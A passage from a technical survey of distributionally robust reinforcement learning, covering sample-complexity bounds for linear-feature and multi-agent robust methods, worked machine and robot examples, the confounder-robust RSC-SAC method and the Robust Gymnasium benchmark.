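The μᵢ are unknown probability distributions over next states, one set for each step, and the rewards are linear in the same features. For example, demand in a shop with millions of combinations of stock, season and price might always be a mixture of 20 basic patterns. The learner then has to learn these 20 patterns, and each record gives information about all the patterns it involves.

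The opponent may replace each pattern μᵢ with any distribution within total variation distance σ of it, choosing separately for each feature and step. This is rectangularity by feature, which becomes the usual rectangularity by state and action when there is one feature for each state and action. Having fewer features restricts the opponent, because changing a pattern changes it for every state that uses it.

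The algorithm, DROP, follows the same plan as DRVI-LCB, with regression in place of counting. After subsampling, it works backwards from the last step and fits the capped next-step values as a linear function of the features. It searches for the best cap for each feature separately, as in the total variation dual formula, and subtracts the penalty

β · Σ φᵢ(s,a) √( (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ over the records at that step.

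The sum in the penalty runs over the d features, and β is of order H√d. A feature that rarely appears in the data has a large entry in Λ⁻¹, which lowers the estimated value of every action that relies on it. With one feature per state and action, the square root is 1/√(N+1). The penalty contains neither σ nor the smallest transition probability, because under total variation the learner estimates means of capped values rather than means of exponentials.

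DROP needs on the order of C·d²H⁴/ε² episodes, where C is a version of the concentrability coefficient that compares the data with the best robust policy feature by feature. The best earlier bound for this problem, by Blanchet and coauthors, was higher by a factor of at least d. Since d² replaces the number of states and actions, the method helps only when there are few features. With 20 features, d² is 400, but with one feature for each state-action pair, it is the square of the number of pairs.

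Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, independently developed a basic method with the same penalty. When the data cover all the features about evenly, it has the same rate as DROP, d²H⁴/ε². All their results assume that the data cover every feature, while DROP's main result applies even to data that cover only the features the best robust policy needs. This gives DROP a considerable advantage on hospital records, where some treatments have never been tried.

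Liu and Xu improve the rate further when the radius σ is large. Their second method gives less weight to records whose next-step values vary a lot, and they use the fact that under total variation the range of robust values is at most about 1/σ. The rate falls to d²H² · min{1/σ², H²}/ε², which is a hundredth of DROP's at H = 100 and σ = 0.1. Wang, Shi and Chi also have a variance-weighted version, DROP-V, with the same general error bound but without this explicit rate. Their proof requires √d ≥ H, which means at least 10,000 features when H = 100. The guarantees for both refinements require full coverage and a great deal of data. Liu and Xu's requires at least on the order of d³H⁶ episodes, which is 8 billion for d = 20 and H = 10, compared with 4 million for the basic rate at ε = 1.

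Liu and Xu also prove the first lower bound for this setting. It leaves a gap of about √d in the error, or d in the number of episodes, and it contains the same worst case over models as the upper bounds. Robust offline learning with features therefore needs data that cover what the best robust policy would encounter under every model in the uncertainty set, not just the nominal one.

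## Which changes in the environment a robust policy withstands

All the sample sizes so far are for the same guarantee. Chi and colleagues state it for a learner with a simulator. With high probability over the draw of the samples, the learned policy satisfies, in every state,

robust value of the learned policy ≥ best robust value − ε.

If the deployed model lies in the uncertainty set, the policy's expected return is therefore at least the best robust value minus ε, even if nobody knows which model in the set is the true one. However, the policy may be far from optimal for that model, and the guarantee does not apply to models outside the set.

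Suppose a machine earns nothing once it has broken down. Running it fast pays 1 per step and breaks it with probability 1% per step, while running it slowly pays 0.4 and never breaks it. With γ = 0.99 and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the opponent can raise the 1% to about 4.1%, but it cannot cause breakdowns at low speed, which never occur under the nominal model. The two policies then have these values:

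| Deployed environment | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.3 | 40 |
| Worst model in the set | 19.6 | 40 |
| Outside the set: a cooling fault breaks 5% of slow runs per step | 50.3 | 6.7 |

The robust policy runs the machine slowly. If nothing changes, it earns a fifth less than the nominal policy. With the cooling fault, it earns far less than both the guaranteed 40 and the nominal policy. A total variation set with σ = 0.05 would have included the fault. The opponent could then break the machine at either speed, and running it fast would have the higher robust value (14.4 against 6.7), so the choice of distance can reverse the decision.

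### Choosing the radius

The theorems take the radius σ as given, and it is impossible to learn from nominal data alone how different the deployed environment will be. In the machine example, the robust policy switches from fast to slow at a chi-square radius of only about 0.0027, so a badly chosen radius can lead to a poor policy.

Knowledge about the application can help set the radius. For example, an engineer who expects the breakdown rate to stay below 4% can convert this into a radius of about 0.09. A simulator draws samples from the nominal model whatever the radius, so the learner can also reuse the same samples to solve the problem for many radii and compare the reward each policy collects with and without a change. The learner then needs enough samples for the radius that requires the most.

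A single radius may still describe the possible changes badly. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Seeing is not Believing* that real changes often affect some parts of the state much more than others. A radius large enough to include these changes makes the policy too cautious, and a smaller one leaves them out. The framework allows a different radius for each state and action, but this means setting more numbers by hand.

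### What rectangularity costs and what it saves

Rectangularity allows the worst case to occur in every state at once. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross ten rooms, and a wet floor makes it slip with probability 0.1. If only one room can be wet at a time, the robot crosses all ten without slipping with probability 0.9. A rectangular total variation set with σ = 0.1 also includes the model in which every floor is wet, where that probability falls to 0.35. The guarantee still holds for one wet room, but the robust policy may take a long detour to avoid a combination of wet floors that cannot occur.

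Without rectangularity, planning becomes much harder. According to the introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), even finding the worst transition probabilities for a single given policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, and the best policy may need to depend on past states and actions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that robust value iteration loses the contraction property that makes it converge.

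Exact planning can be efficient when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) analyse robust policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the worst-case value of the current policy and switches to better actions. For total variation sets and a fixed discount factor, they improve earlier bounds on the number of arithmetic steps. Their bounds are strongly polynomial, meaning that they grow polynomially with the size of the problem and do not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. They also prove such bounds for several other sets, including those that limit each transition probability to an interval.

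They also show how to write any problem whose uncertainty sets have flat sides as a single linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, and how to turn any linear program into a robust problem of this class, even at a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would therefore give one for the whole class at a fixed discount factor, and vice versa. Problems with chi-square or KL sets fall outside the class because these sets have curved boundaries, but robust value iteration still solves them to any desired accuracy.

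*Robust Markov Decision Processes* discusses r-rectangularity, a compromise between full rectangularity and none, in which the opponent changes a few underlying factors separately. The feature-based sets of Wang, Shi and Chi are an example. In the robot example, if all ten floors shared one factor, the opponent could not make each one slippery independently. The model would still have to contain the right factors, and a separate factor for each room would again allow ten wet floors at once.

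### Wrong rewards and misread states

The main theorems cover changes in the transitions. Adding uncertain rewards is easy if the reward for each state-action pair varies separately, because the planner can then use the lowest possible reward for each pair. It becomes hard if the rewards vary together. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the opponent picks one complete reward table from a finite list, even if the transition set is rectangular.

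The theorems also assume that the policy receives the true state, but under total variation they still cover some sensor errors. Suppose a sensor misreads the state with probability η at each step, independently of earlier errors. The policy then sometimes takes an action meant for another state, which changes the next-state distribution by at most η. So if rewards depend only on the state, the guarantee holds for any η up to σ. The same argument covers actions that fail with probability up to σ. It does not cover a sensor that is slightly wrong at every step, because the policy could take the wrong action every time, and the total variation distance could be as large as 1.

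### Several agents

A small change in a shared environment can alter how all the agents in it behave. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game between a fisherman and the authorities, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. A parameter of the environment is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The ordinary equilibrium computed for the first city ends with a revoked licence, while the one for the second ends with no punishment. The robust equilibrium is stable across both cities.

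In their robust Markov game, n agents choose actions simultaneously for H steps, and the next state depends on all the actions. Each agent i has its own rewards and radius σᵢ, and scores a joint policy by its own worst case within that radius. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. A robust coarse correlated equilibrium is a less demanding condition that lets agents coordinate through a shared random signal, provided no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to ignore it.

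Each agent's guarantee applies only when the others follow their equilibrium policies. The agents' policies may also guard against different environments, since the worst model for one agent can be a good model for another.

The algorithm of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, DR-NVI, estimates the nominal model from samples of every combination of actions in every state and then plans on the estimate. With Aᵢ actions for agent i and total variation sets, it finds either kind of equilibrium to accuracy ε with a number of samples of order

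S H³ · (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε² · min{ H, 1/σ_min },

where σ_min is the smallest radius. The last factor has the same form as in the single-agent result, so larger radii can again reduce the number of samples. Their lower bound has the largest Aᵢ in place of the product and agrees with the upper bound in every other respect. For ten agents with five actions each, the product is almost 9.8 million and the largest Aᵢ is 5. The product grows exponentially with the number of agents, which researchers call the curse of multiagency.

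Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the product with a sum, but for a different uncertainty set. In the earlier game, each combination of actions has its own worst case. In the new one, an agent averages the transition probabilities over what the others are likely to do, and the uncertainty set is centred on this average. Suppose another driver yields half the time, and the next state is worth 10 if they yield and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.1, the earlier set gives worst-case values of 9 if the driver yields and 0 if not, which average to 4.5. The new set allows the average probability of reaching the better state to fall by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the value to 4. Shi, Gai and colleagues cite experiments in behavioural economics in which people treat uncertainty about other players in this combined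 way.

The new set helps because a learner can sample the average directly by letting the other agents act. The algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, works backwards from the last step of the episode and runs K rounds at each step. In every round:

1. For each agent, state and action of that agent, it draws N next states, with the other agents acting according to their current policies.
2. From these samples, it estimates the averaged transition probabilities and computes the worst-case value with the dual formula for total variation.
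3. It updates a running average of these values and makes the actions with high averages exponentially more likely in the next round.

The output is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, which approximates a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. (Finding a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples even in ordinary games.) The total number of samples is of order

S H⁶ · (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / ε⁴ · min{ H, 1/σ_min }.

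In an ordinary game, one sample per round is enough because values are linear in the transition probabilities, so the errors cancel over the rounds. Worst-case values are not linear, so each round needs its own accurate estimate. Both K and N therefore grow with 1/ε², and their product grows with 1/ε⁴.

With ten agents, five actions each and H = 10, replacing the product with the sum cuts the number of samples required by a factor of about 195,000. The additional factor of H³/ε² raises it by a factor of 1,000 at ε = 1 and 100,000 at ε = 0.1, so the net reduction is about 195-fold at ε = 1 but only twofold at ε = 0.1. With two agents, the new method needs more samples than the old one at both values of ε. These comparisons ignore constants, and Shi, Gai and colleagues caution that the rates are for different problems. Their lower bound has the same form as the earlier one, and the new method's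 requirement exceeds it by a factor of H³/ε² times at most the number of agents.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), by other researchers, extends this work to very large or infinite state spaces by describing the environment with d features. One of its algorithms learns by interacting with the environment, and its accumulated loss over T episodes is of order d · max Aᵢ · H²√T, which again avoids the product of the Aᵢ.

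### Misleading correlations

Ding and colleagues studied changes that break a pattern in the training data. In one of their simulated driving tasks, traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, but a policy may learn to rely on the correlation and fail when the roads are busy at night. Human activity is a hidden confounder because it affects both brightness and traffic but is not part of the observed state.

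Their model therefore places the uncertainty set around the distribution of the confounder instead of the transitions. They prove that for every confounder radius above 1/2 in total variation, there are problems in which the best policy for an ordinary robust MDP, whatever radius that MDP uses, falls short by at least T/8, where T is the episode length. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, this is an eighth of the largest possible total reward.

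The confounder is unobserved, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, only imitates the effect of changing it. It replaces one component of a recorded state, such as brightness, with the value from another record that differs strongly in that component but is otherwise similar. A learned model, penalized for using unnecessary inputs, then predicts the next state and reward for the altered state. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning method, trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

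Ding and colleagues compared RSC-SAC with seven other methods on eight driving and robot-arm tasks. The table shows the average rewards for four of these tasks after the correlation changed, scaled so that 1 is the reward of plain SAC without any change.

| Method | Brightness | Crossing | Lift | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| SAC with Gaussian noise on states | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
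| SAC with uniform noise on states | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| ATLA (trained adversary alters states) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest average on all eight tasks, and it scored between 0.92 and 1.06 when nothing was changed. Training against noise sometimes made SAC worse; on the Crossing task, for example, Gaussian noise lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.47. Preparing for the wrong kind of change can therefore hurt, but this result does not test the theorems directly, because the noise methods perturb the recorded states and do not solve a robust Bellman equation over an uncertainty set. RSC-SAC scored only 0.44 under strong random noise on the Lift task, about the same as plain SAC at 0.46. It also became too cautious when more than 80% of the data were altered, and Ding and colleagues tested it only on states with few components.

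Gu, Shi and colleagues later retested the method on a door task and a lifting task in *Robust Gymnasium* (2025). They found that its rewards were steadier than those of ATLA and DBC, another earlier method, but noted that generating the altered data makes training less efficient. Shi and Chi coauthored both papers, so this was not an independent replication.

### Robust Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* is a collection of more than 60 simulated tasks in eleven groups. They range from simple control games and mazes to robot arms, dexterous hands and humanoids, and some involve safety constraints or several cooperating agents. A user can disturb what the policy observes (the state or the reward), the action it takes, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, a change chosen by an adversary, a change in the robot's body or a change in its surroundings. It can apply throughout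 training and testing or only during testing.

Gu and colleagues tested ten algorithms, each on one or a few tasks. They report the results mainly as training curves and describe the declines in words, without an overall percentage.

- **Standard methods.** The rewards of PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, fell quickly on a simulated running robot as noise on its observations or actions increased. They fell most when the noise appeared only during testing. SAC also did worse under disturbance.
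- **Robust methods.** OMPO, which its designers built for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind or the robot's proportions varied. The other three were RSC, ATLA and DBC.
- **Safe methods.** CRPO deteriorated quickly when noise affected its actions or its safety signal. PCRPO held up better, and in some tests it did better with noise than without.
- **Multi-agent methods.** MAPPO and IPPO both lost reward. For MAPPO, disturbing only some of the agents did less damage than disturbing all of them.

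In another test, a large language model received a description of the task and the current state and reward, then gave PPO false observations. These lowered rewards more than uniform random noise in the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

These experiments differ from the settings of the theorems in several ways. The tasks have continuous states and the policies are neural networks, whereas the theorems assume finite tables or known linear features. The benchmark usually measures average reward under a particular disturbance, while a robust value is the minimum over a whole set of models. In many of the tests the algorithms also train under the disturbance, but the theorems assume that all data come from the nominal model. The tests that add noise only after training are closer to this assumption, but they add it to every observation, which can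 take the deployed environment outside any total variation set with σ below 1. Neither PPO nor SAC optimizes for a worst case, and Chi and her coauthors did not prove sample bounds for any of the ten algorithms.
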